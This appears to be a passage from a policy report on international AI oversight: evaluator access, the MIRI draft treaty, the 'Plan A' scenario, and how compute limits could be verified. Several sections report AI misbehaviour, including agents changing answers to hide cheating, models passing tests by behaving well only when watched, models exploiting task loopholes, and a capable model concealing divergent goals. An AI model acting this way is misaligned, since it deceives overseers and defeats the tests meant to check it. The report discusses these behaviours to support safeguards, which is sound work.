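Whatever its charter says, an international organisation can enter a company's data centre only if the company agrees or a government with authority over the company orders it to allow access. The European Union's AI Office may demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act because the Union can make law for its members and fine companies that sell there. The UN has no such power, so a global body would need authority under American and Chinese law to examine the leading models on its own terms.

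One way round this is to leave testing to national institutes. The American institute would test Anthropic's models and a Chinese one would test Z.ai's, while the international body approved the methods and repeated a sample of the tests. Governments would accept this much more easily than foreign inspectors, but each institute would be judging companies that its own government wants to succeed. Amodei's resident evaluators would see more, including how companies use their models internally, but their independence would depend on who hired, paid and could dismiss them.

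How much access evaluators get matters as much as their right to it. Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that evaluators who can only question a model and read its answers will miss problems. Evaluators can do more if they can also study the model's internal calculations, adjust its parameters, and read the developer's training records. The behaviour of recent models strengthens this argument. Bengio told the Council that agents had changed their answers to hide cheating, and a model that behaves well only when tested could pass a test that relies on its answers alone.

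Giving inspectors deeper access to a model makes it easier to steal. A copy of a frontier model's parameters is worth billions of dollars to a competitor, and a hostile state might place an agent among the inspectors. Even asking a model ordinary questions carries some risk, because developers can train a model on the answers of a better one. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this.

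Evaluators can limit these dangers by working on the developer's premises, using its computers, and taking away only the results. They also need to keep their test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass. Both sides could use a sealed computer that runs the test without showing the questions to the developer or the model's parameters to the evaluator. This works fairly well for a standard test but is less suitable for an open-ended investigation, in which a researcher notices something odd and wants to follow it up.

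Publication also carries a risk, because a full report on how a model helped design a pathogen could serve as a guide. The Paris Call limits publication to non-sensitive findings but does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and a company might use that label for anything embarrassing. The risk of misuse is greater for Delangue's agent traces, because a log that lets defenders understand an attack may also let others repeat it.

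Any institute in the world can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and examine every parameter without asking permission. A global body could therefore scrutinise China's leading open models more thoroughly than America's closed ones, but only after the open models had been released and could no longer be recalled.

### Keeping up with the models

Consensus bodies are slow. World leaders agreed to create the UN panel in September 2024. The General Assembly settled its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members the following February, and the panel presented preliminary findings in July 2026. That is quick by UN standards, but the first report still took 22 months, and no government has to follow it. International technical standards typically take about three years from proposal to publication, by which time the models that prompted them are far behind the most advanced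 ones.

The Security Council has become quicker to meet about AI but has not made more decisions. In September 2025, officials and industry leaders urged the Council and the General Assembly to establish international mechanisms for controlling AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Speakers made much the same request a year later. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes repeated debates and statements, and an informal dialogue on 2 September 2026.

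Slowness is a weaker objection to a standing body than to a series of conferences, provided the founding states delegate enough authority. They could agree once on lasting duties, such as testing for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and reporting serious incidents within 72 hours. A technical committee could then change the tests every few months by majority vote, so a government might face a stricter test that it had voted against. Russia's insistence on consensus rules out majority voting, and the Trump administration's position would too. A smaller group of willing states could accept it sooner, but its tests would apply to the leading developers only if they wanted to sell in those states or their own governments consented.

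### What poorer states would gain

The body's most useful service to a country without a frontier developer might be to run an evaluation the country could not afford. Kenya's health ministry, for example, may want to know whether a model gives safe medical advice in Swahili, but an American company has little commercial reason to prioritize that question. Prompt incident reports would also help a small government whose security agencies are even less likely than Australia's to notice an intrusion. Membership would give such a country a vote on standards that will otherwise reach it in products other countries have already approved.

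The Call for Control promises access to expertise and evaluation "across all regions", which may be partly why Kenya and South Africa signed, but it promises no money, chips or models. In New Delhi, Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing, which is less than the cost of the chips in a single large training cluster.

Strict standards could also hurt some poorer states. A hospital that cannot afford a closed American model can use a Chinese open-weight one instead. If the new body delayed such models for safety tests, or advised against publishing the strongest ones, these users would be affected first. Their governments would have more reason to accept the delay if membership also brought cheaper access to models that had passed.

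## The case for a treaty that limits the most dangerous development

Shared tests make AI safer only if the testers know which results show that a system is safe. Supporters of a verified treaty doubt that anyone could know this about superintelligence, so they want states to stop or slow the work that leads to it. The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. It contains fifteen draft articles and a commentary on each.

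They argue that nobody can give a model a particular goal by adjusting its parameters by hand, because training sets billions of them automatically. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, despite their developers' efforts. A standards body has no better methods than the developers, so it could not tell whether a superintelligence was safe to build. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), he adds that a capable model might notice that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needs to. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody could try again after a failure that permanently disempowered humanity.

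Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These are opinions about an unprecedented event. But a government can take the proposal seriously without sharing MIRI's much gloomier view, because safety regulators in other industries act on far smaller risks.

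One country could not achieve much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Two governments in charge

Article I forbids members to develop superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how close to superintelligence developers can safely get, Article I also forbids work that materially advances towards it. Members would presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so a developer could not use harmless intentions as a defence.

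Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the system day to day under a director-general. The director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member can veto the agency's decisions, and the Council acts only by consensus. Other states can join the agreement and propose amendments, but only the Council can adopt them.

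The mutual veto would let China and the United States each block inspections on its own territory. Under Article X, members can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, up to 20 times a year in any one country, but the Council must approve each one by consensus. Neither China nor the United States could be found in breach without its own agreement. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and the agency would pass them everything it learned.

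MIRI's researchers have also published a version that shares control among more states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected by all the states in the treaty, with one vote each. A majority can order an inspection. This version would work better against a superpower that cheats, but a superpower seems less likely to sign it.

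### Limits on training, chips and research

Article IV sets the training limits, using thresholds that Article II defines.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
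| More than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

The draft's upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, used about three times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better algorithms.

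The agency could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could continue to use existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had already exceeded the upper limit by mid-2025, but companies could not build much better models.

Under Article V, members have 120 days to find every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and put it in a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Governments must update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about a week to reach the lower training threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

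Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories, and Article VII provides for continuous checks on how owners use their chips. If inspectors cannot tell whether a facility is complying, its chips must be switched off.

The most unusual limits, in Article VIII, are on research. They cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of training models outside monitored facilities, and better AI chips. The agency would decide which research to ban and which to monitor. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Article IX requires each country to set up its own agency that can penalise researchers. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps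 a few hundred are essential to frontier work.

### Staying out and getting out

Non-parties could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If a non-party or a member still appeared to be working towards superintelligence, Article XII would allow "Protective Actions", ranging from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first. They would have to minimise harm to civilians, explain the attack publicly and stop once the threat had gone.

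Leaving the treaty would be almost as hard as staying outside it. Under Article XV, a state must give 12 months' notice and prove that it cannot train dangerous models afterwards. It must disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or hand them over to an arrangement the Council approves. For the United States, that would mean giving up most of the world's AI compute on terms that China had accepted. The Senate would normally have to approve this.

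The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work. They also want strong protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. All this could take decades. Because the Council decides by consensus, either superpower could keep the limits in place after the other thought them unnecessary.

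Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants such an agreement yet. They describe how the governments could reach one in stages, starting with joint declarations, shared information and secure channels between officials. The US–China dialogue of 2026 resembles those early stages.

### Plan A's slower race

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a less restrictive design, "Plan A", in *AI 2040*. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and his colleagues think that people can delay superintelligence, but not indefinitely, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

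In the scenario described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their computing facilities and pause all new training. After long negotiations, they resume it under rules that require developers to publish their research. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that anyone could see roughly what a company's own researchers see, such as its training code, and could run the same experiments. Conversations with customers would stay private, and companies would not release the parameters of frontier models, because secret projects and terrorists could use them.

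Companies could then train better models up to a ceiling that both governments raise together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes a second pause in the mid-2030s, when models match the best human experts. Many of these models would work on alignment in guarded data centres. If they failed to solve it, the pause could continue.

| Question | MIRI draft | Plan A |
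|---|---|---|
| Can companies build better general models? | Only within the 10^24 FLOP limit and with approved methods | Yes, up to a ceiling that rises in steps |
| What happens to research? | The agency bans or monitors the most dangerous kinds | Developers publish it, and governments may agree to ban a method |
| Who decides? | A council on which the United States and China each have a veto | National regulators, with governments bargaining over disputes |
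| When do the limits lift? | When the Council agrees, possibly after decades | Gradually, with superintelligence around 2040 or later |
| What if the deal ends? | A departing state loses its large chip clusters | Both sides lose the data centres built since the deal |

The last row matters because Plan A lets both countries keep adding chips. If the deal collapsed, they could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. So the plan has each country build its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. The owner would destroy the chips rather than let its rival take them.

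Kokotajlo's team prefers gradual progress to a long halt because it expects any agreement to fail eventually. Governments would also miss some chips, but Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could locate 98.5 per cent, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The team says a full shutdown is better for anyone who expects a stable deal and doubts that more capable models would help solve alignment before becoming dangerous themselves.

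The Plan A team puts the chance that anything like the plan happens at 5 to 20 per cent. According to a comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, the project's modelling gives about even odds that the deal would dissolve or badly degrade before 2040. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if something like Plan A happens, and he defends the plan only as better than the alternatives.

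Plan A also has no settled way to resolve disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release, American regulators object, and the two presidents argue until both agree to a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would be unlikely to give each other such power over their economies without knowing how these disputes would be settled. One of Plan A's developers replied that openness with case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present situation, and invited better proposals. The MIRI draft has clear procedures, under which a deadlock between inspectors stops a medium-sized training run. Under Plan A, a deadlock would leave the ceiling unchanged but allow a disputed method to stay in use.

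### Better algorithms and scientific freedom

A limit on compute weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, four years of progress would cut it by a factor of 81, and a model that now takes two years to train on 16 H100s would take nine days. The draft's numbers may already be out of date, because they reflect the algorithms of mid-2025. After 18 months of progress at the same rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would be about as productive as one of 5 × 10^24 FLOP was then. OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, which Scher and colleagues class as near the frontier.

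The agency could respond to this objection by lowering the thresholds. But lower thresholds would eventually bring ordinary computers under inspection, which Scher and colleagues call morally undesirable, so they want to limit research too. A sudden breakthrough could still defeat the limits. As an example, they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

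The draft also assumes that models already in use cannot do much to advance AI research, which was more plausible when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft than it is now. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs before everyone else's. If existing models can find better algorithms, inspectors would have to check how people use them as well as whether anyone is training new ones. The draft would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the models responsible had already been trained.

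Restrictions on teaching and publishing would heavily burden science. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". They point to the secrecy rules for nuclear weapons and to biologists' voluntary agreement in 1975 not to perform certain genetic experiments. Neither case closely resembles AI. Nuclear weapons design has few civilian uses, whereas a better way to train a general model might also help a hospital or a translator. It is also unresolved whether the US government may treat privately produced ideas as secret from the moment they are created. The government dropped a 1979 case over a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb before the Supreme Court could rule.

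Plan A shows that slowing the race does not require a broad ban on research, so the objection to limiting research is partly an objection to MIRI's design. However, Plan A's openness would let a secret project copy every published improvement. A halt lasting decades would be hard to maintain without some limits on research, so anyone who finds those limits unacceptable also has an objection to the goal of a long halt.

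### Concentrated power and the risk of war

A body that knows where the world's AI chips are, inspects how people use them and tracks researchers could be used for repression. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That answer will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be giving up some freedom for certain to avoid a loss that is speculative.

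Critics raise the same objection to Plan A. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that its monitoring equipment would give governments physical access to nearly everything people do with AI. Only about 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would run with a full guarantee that companies keep no record of users' requests. Plan A's side replied that the plan could work with much more private use. The two sides are arguing about the plan's design. Stronger privacy rules, independent courts or the 15-member council would help, but any verified limit on training gives somebody the power to look inside data centres.

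Article XII creates the greatest danger of war. If India stayed outside the MIRI agreement and trained a model for its own languages with 10^25 FLOP, members would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence and could bomb the data centre if sanctions failed. Members would have promised not to retaliate against one another for such an attack, but India, which has nuclear weapons, would have made no such promise. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

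Scher and colleagues answer that states already use force against weapons programmes, as Israel and the United States did against Iran in 2025, and that written conditions make abuse less likely. The Council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could veto criticism of its own strike.

A halt fails if a capable state can ignore it, so a treaty needs to put some pressure on states that don't join. It doesn't have to authorise force in advance. Members could instead rely on denying chips to non-members and paying states to join, at least while very few companies can make the chips. Plan A mostly threatens data centres that their owners have deliberately made vulnerable, so carrying out the threat would kill fewer people. But a government might trigger their destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety, for instance because its rival's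 economy depended on them more than its own did.

### The price of waiting

One objection to the goal of limiting development is that, if superintelligence could cure diseases, people will die while governments wait. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths. A 10 per cent risk of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so removing that risk would justify a delay of about 13 years. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the same reasoning would justify a delay of more than 130 years. At a risk of 1 per cent, the two delays fall to about 1.3 and 13 years.

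This calculation leaves out future generations, whose lives would strengthen the case for waiting. It also assumes that a delay removes the whole risk, which overstates that case. The MIRI draft would preserve some of the benefits of AI by allowing specialised medical models. Plan A predicts much larger benefits, with an economy that doubles roughly every year by the mid-2030s and a public dividend for the many people without jobs. Those forecasts are far more speculative than the claim that existing models would remain useful.

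### Why China might refuse

China's economic strategy would strain either agreement. Chan (2026), a specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI to boost many industries and services, and are not aiming for human-level general AI. At first sight, this makes a ban on superintelligence easy for Beijing to accept, since it would give up nothing it seeks.

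But the MIRI draft would also restrict things China does want. It would halt advances in chip manufacturing while Chinese companies are still trying to catch up, and give Washington a veto over China's purchases of chipmaking machines. Chinese developers, which use open-weight models to win customers abroad, could not release stronger ones. Local officials, who are under pressure to deliver growth, would have a reason to overlook undeclared computing centres. The draft also requires members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, so the Chinese government would have to let American officials question its scientists and accept that some might leave with secrets.

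China may also object to being kept in second place. Some critics of Plan A expect China to accept equality with the United States but not a permanent American lead, which they expect Washington to insist on. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China, which is ahead in batteries, robots and electricity generation, may not believe it needs a deal to protect it from an American lead of a few months. Plan A's developer conceded that this would weaken China's motive for a deal, but noted that a shrinking lead would give the United States more reason to want one.

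Equal ceilings or access to chips could address some of these concerns about the treaty's terms. But no change in the terms would satisfy a government that counted on increasingly capable general models for growth and saw little danger in them. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects the regulation to slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American work.

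## Whether compliance could be verified

Both the MIRI draft and Plan A assume that the United States and China could each check whether the other was complying. Some promises about AI would be fairly easy to check and others close to impossible. Inspectors with access to a data centre can already count its chips, but they cannot yet tell with much confidence what those chips are computing. They may never be able to detect a better training method that a few researchers have worked out on a whiteboard.

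### What there is to count

The chips used to train a frontier model are much harder to hide than the data or algorithms. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) therefore treats computing power as the natural thing to check, since training a frontier model requires a great deal of it and outsiders can detect it. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity alone would be a poor substitute because it has so many other uses.

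Checking would start with declarations. Each country would list its large data centres, the chips in them and the work those chips had done. Baker and colleagues divide the rest of the job into four questions:

- Did the declared work take place as described?
- Did it comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do any other large-scale work?
- Does the country have large clusters of chips that it has not declared?

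A rational party that intends to cheat will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden computing clusters, that party will build a hidden cluster, and the system's effective detection rate will be 20 per cent.

### Large and small training runs

A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the upper limit in the MIRI draft, needs about 290 chips for 100 days.

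These two projects look very different from outside because one draws far more power. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. At that rate, 29,000 chips draw about 47 megawatts and 290 chips draw about half a megawatt.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above roughly 10 megawatts. Their cooling equipment makes them recognisable, because a row of tall cooling towers looks odd beside a fairly small building. One program for classifying satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre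 container with ordinary air-conditioning units. Satellite images would therefore reveal the 29,000-chip project, unless its owner tried to hide it, but not the 290-chip project. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

A cheat could also spread a training run over many small sites that exchange their results from time to time. Parshall looked at whether electricity records would reveal sites with only 16 chips. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use at least as much power as such a site, but most businesses use far less at night, while AI training runs around the clock. Only 6 of 796 measured buildings of a suitable size had a similarly steady load. There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites. Parshall estimated that each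 site drew about as much power as 16 AI chips. The electricity company compared readings from different points on its network and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

This method would miss chips on the premises of a much larger electricity customer, so inspectors would have to visit to find them. Parshall calculates that in many scenarios the United States would need about as many visits as its workplace-safety agency already makes, roughly 30,000 a year.

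Spreading chips across many sites hides a small training run much better than a large one. With 16 chips at each site, the larger project needs about 1,800 sites and the smaller one 18. If inspectors had a 1 per cent chance of finding any given site, they would almost certainly find at least one of the 1,800, but only have a 17 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 18.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. If that amount falls threefold each year, the estimate that the MIRI draft relies on, then after four years a developer could match today's 10^26 FLOP model with about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, or 100 days on about 360 chips. Governments could leave the threshold at 10^26, where they can still check it, but it would no longer stop the models it was meant to stop. If they lowered it, they would have to search for clusters in ordinary-looking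 commercial buildings. Limits on research would slow the change. Parshall assumes that methods would improve by 50 per cent a year under rules like MIRI's, in which case the same fall would take almost eleven years.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking AI chips from the factory, because searching for suspicious buildings is a poor way to find them. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could register each new chip at the plant, follow it to a declared data centre, and install cameras to make sure it stays there.

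Inspectors would not need to check every chip every time. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and has secretly removed 1,000. Inspectors who look for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is more than thirty times what a 10^26 FLOP run needs. Nobody knows how many of these chips are in one place, and most may belong to small, law-abiding companies. But smuggled chips provide perhaps a third of China's compute, and their owners have good reason not to declare them, so a first inventory might have to include an amnesty.

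Verification would be easier after a complete inventory of existing chips, because new chips could come only from factories under observation. A secret factory for frontier chips is not a realistic worry for now, because such plants are so large and complex.

Chips might eventually report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach computers in known places. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought a version secure against a hostile government was at least two years away. Inspections require no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

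### Six ways to see what chips are doing

The same chips can train a banned model or run an approved one for customers, so knowing where the chips are does not show how their owners use them. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of evidence, each of which could in principle answer all four of their questions.

| Layer | What it observes | What the inspector learns | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
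| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that a chip handles | Potentially everything, though the system can limit the answer to "pass" or "fail" | Basic versions exist, but a skilled state could probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Designs and early prototypes |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, heat or electromagnetic signals | Roughly how much computing took place and of what kind | Tests on real chips |
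| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Reports of violations | Governments could set them up quickly |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to agreed questions | Inconsistencies and accidental admissions | Governments could start quickly |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies, hackers and intercepted messages reveal | Potentially a lot, but often in a form it cannot share | In use already |

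Security features in the chips would give the clearest evidence of compliance. A chip could keep a signed record of how it produced each model. Confidential computing could then let an inspector run a sealed test on the model without exposing either side's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But the inspector has to trust hardware that the other side may have designed, built or tampered with. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in such features on its own and AMD's processors. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

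Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. Both governments could examine their design, watch them being made and take apart a random sample. Inspectors would also rerun randomly chosen pieces of the declared training on a computer that both sides guard, to check that the results match. The sensors would show whether the chips had done more work than was declared. For precise results, every chip might need its own sensor or tap, so millions would have to be made and installed. Using one for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would make it easier to hide work.

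The methods that rely on people are crude, but they need the least preparation. Many people work on a leading AI model, and any of them might report a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Far fewer may dare to speak up in a country that watches its researchers closely, and a government could give the secret work to a small, carefully chosen team. AI is also taking over much of AI researchers' work, so fewer people will know what a company is doing.

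The layers are more likely to catch a violation together than alone. If three of them each had an even chance of catching a particular violation, and their failures were unrelated, at least one would catch it seven times out of eight. The layers can also protect one another. For example, a state that wanted to tamper with a chip's security features would need engineers, any of whom might report it. However, failures are often related. A cluster hidden from inspectors would have no taps, no sensors and no staff for them to interview, so detection would depend on intelligence agencies and the occasional whistleblower.

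### A state with billions to spend on cheating

Methods that work well against a company may fail against a government. Scher and Thiergart assume that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat inspectors, has some of the world's best hackers, and has physical access to its own chips. They warn against confusing what companies do to save money with what is possible. Companies put thousands of chips in one building because that is the cheapest way to train a model, but a state determined to hide its training could pay for a less efficient method.

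Scher and Thiergart want verification to make cheating much harder, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long. A run that now takes 100 days would take over 27 years, by which time its results would be worthless. Weaker measures are still useful if governments combine several of them. Since a large run could be split across many smaller data centres, inspectors might also have to monitor sites with only about 5,000 chips.

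Most of the methods reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. The review's main reason for optimism is that access for inspectors can often replace new technology. For example, inspectors could limit how much data flows in and out of a group of 128 chips, leaving enough capacity to answer text questions but too little to take part efficiently in a larger training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and return regularly, but would not need to see any of the company's code. If a government refuses such visits, verification has to wait until trustworthy devices are developed.

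### Tests and prototypes in 2026

Several researchers have tested power sensors on real chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two experiments from earlier that year in which software learned to tell training from other work with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. One used the current a chip drew, and the other used the chip's own activity readings. Most attempts to disguise the training failed, but detection fell as low as 43 per cent for one disguise the software had not seen before.

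Kimpson recorded what permitted work looked like on a single Nvidia H200 chip and had a monitor flag anything else. The monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator hides some training in the original recording, the monitor may accept training as normal and raise no alarm.

False alarms would also be a problem at scale. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 29,000 chips would produce about 79,000 a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off thousands together, but a test on one chip cannot show how well that would work. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear signals in stages, from a request for an explanation to a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

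Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising what kind it was. A power meter records energy, and the energy a chip uses for each operation varies with how it does the work. Suppose the declared work could take anything from 80 to 100 units of energy. An operator that does it with 80 can use the other 20 for hidden work without making the total look abnormal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster type of arithmetic. When inspectors could also rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to about 6 per cent.

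Whether 6 per cent is good enough depends on the size of training run the rule restricts. In a data centre with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, 6 per cent is about 5 × 10^23 operations a day. An operator might hide a run of 10^24 FLOP in two days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than six months, which gives the other layers of verification time to detect it.

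Work on whole data centres is at an earlier stage. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that an external power meter could detect training hidden among the everyday use of finished models, as long as the chips were training in step. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a network tap that neither side would have to take on trust, but offers only a schematic. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that rival states could add quickly to existing data centres.

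Two companies are trying to build working systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that taps network traffic and reruns declared work. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to fit verification equipment to two servers with eight H100s each. An independent team would try to defeat the equipment without showing Lucid the test plan in advance, and the results would be public even if they were bad. Both companies have a commercial interest in verification, but the field needs open tests like this by outsiders.

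The field of AI verification is still small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. According to Baker and colleagues, grants for one leading family of verification devices came to $4.1 million in 2024, which would buy fewer than 140 H100 chips. Slow progress on that budget is weak evidence of what governments could achieve if they funded the work.

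### Why a pause gets harder to check

Inspectors have to catch a violation early enough for the other side to respond. Gan argues that this becomes harder every month during a pause in AI development, because both countries keep adding chips. A country that breaks the pause after two years has far more compute than one that breaks it on the first day, so it can catch up with the leader sooner.

In Gan's model, a leading country and a following country agree to stop improving their AI systems for 36 months. Either can secretly start again. If monitoring detects this in time, the other country restarts too and they return to an open race. If it doesn't, the country that cheated gains a decisive advantage. Each country gets 2.5 points if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it waits while its rival pulls ahead.

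Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured in expected detections per month of cheating, and w the months available to respond. The chance that cheating escapes detection is e^(−mw), so the expected score from cheating is 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw). Cheating stops being attractive when that score is no more than 2.5, which requires mw to be at least 0.383. If the time available to respond halves, the minimum monitoring intensity doubles.

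But monitoring takes away 27 points per unit of m, and neither country will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by avoiding a race, so m can be at most about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if there are at least 6.9 months to respond. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, and the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months, and the agreement is then no longer worth keeping, even though neither country has broken it and the gap between their models has not changed.

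| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its own programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research, and can verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cannot start |

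Gan chose these inputs for illustration, and the dates are not forecasts. When Gan replaces the example's mild risks with the much higher ones from the scenario it is based on, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Early in the pause, the leader's threat to restart deters nobody, because a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather wait.

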